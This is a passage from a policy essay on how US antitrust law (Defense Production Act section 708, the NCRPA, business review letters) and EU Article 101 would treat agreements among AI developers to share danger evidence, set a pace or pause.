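Congress could create an antitrust exemption for companies that share evidence that a model is dangerous, as it did in 2015 for companies that share information about cyber threats. An exemption for pacing agreements would be harder to write, because Congress would have to decide who sets the pace and when the agreement ends. Hardly any of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) wanted one. One expert feared that technology would soon make the law obsolete, and another pointed to a long history of industries using safety to justify anticompetitive standards.

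Felstead thought the cleanest solution was for Congress to require developers to stop at specified capability thresholds. Companies that obey a law aren't conspiring, so they would need no antitrust exemption. The legal minimums for safety compute that the AI Futures Project proposed would have the same advantage. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Amodei now wants a legal "speed limit" on AI that builds better AI, which would have it too. But a compulsory limit is ordinary regulation, so a government that adopted one would be abandoning indicative planning for that purpose.

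Section 708 of the Defense Production Act is the existing law closest to a French commission. It lets the government bring companies together to make voluntary agreements when conditions may threaten national defense. The attorney general must find that a less anticompetitive agreement would not achieve the same purpose. Antitrust officials can attend the meetings, and companies that follow the approved terms get a defense against antitrust suits, including private ones. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used section 708 to coordinate the supply of protective equipment and other medical goods during the pandemic.

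This route would suit a plan to build data centers and power stations, if the government could tie the plan to defense. Using it for a slowdown would be harder to justify. The law's definition of national defense includes protecting critical infrastructure, and officials could argue that dangerous AI threatens that infrastructure, but companies have mostly used these agreements to increase supply. An administration that dismisses the whole idea as an attempt by leading companies to keep out competitors is also unlikely to sponsor an agreement.

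The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers weaker protection for joint research. Companies notify the Justice Department and the FTC of a joint venture. If someone sues, the court must use the rule of reason, and the companies owe only actual damages if they lose. In the earlier example, damages would fall from $720 million to $240 million. The act could cover a shared laboratory that develops tests for deception. It would not cover a pause, because it generally excludes agreements that restrict what members research outside the venture.

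Finally, the agencies could issue guidance. They withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration among competitors in December 2024 and have since opened a public inquiry into replacing them. A company can also describe a specific proposal to the Justice Department and ask for a *business review letter* stating whether the department currently intends to challenge it. Several of the Chamber's experts favored this, and one stressed that replies would have to be prompt. In 2020 the agencies promised to answer pandemic-related requests within seven days. A letter doesn't stop private plaintiffs or states from suing, so Amodei's "narrow waiver" would protect companies much less if it came from an agency rather than Congress.

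Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing avenues leave more room for joint safety work than the dispute over a waiver suggests. That seems right for research and testing. But section 708 is the only existing route that offers strong protection for an agreed pace, and nobody has used it for that purpose.

### European competition law

An AI plan would also have to comply with European Union competition law, because all the large American developers have customers there. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty forbids agreements that restrict competition, and the European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide sales. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by revealing the cartel.

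Unlike section 1, Article 101 has a written exception. An agreement is lawful if it improves production or promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition. In 1999 the Commission used this exception to approve an agreement among makers of washing machines to stop producing the least efficient models. An American court might have condemned this limit on sales per se, but customers would save on electricity and pollution would fall. Developers who agreed not to release models that failed a safety test could make a similar argument. That argument would be harder to make for a general slowdown, which would also keep safe improvements from customers.

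Under EU law, government encouragement doesn't excuse a cartel. In 2003 the Commission fined French farming and slaughterhouse federations for agreeing on minimum beef prices during the mad cow crisis. The French agriculture minister had pressed for the agreement, and the Commission reduced the fines partly for that reason.
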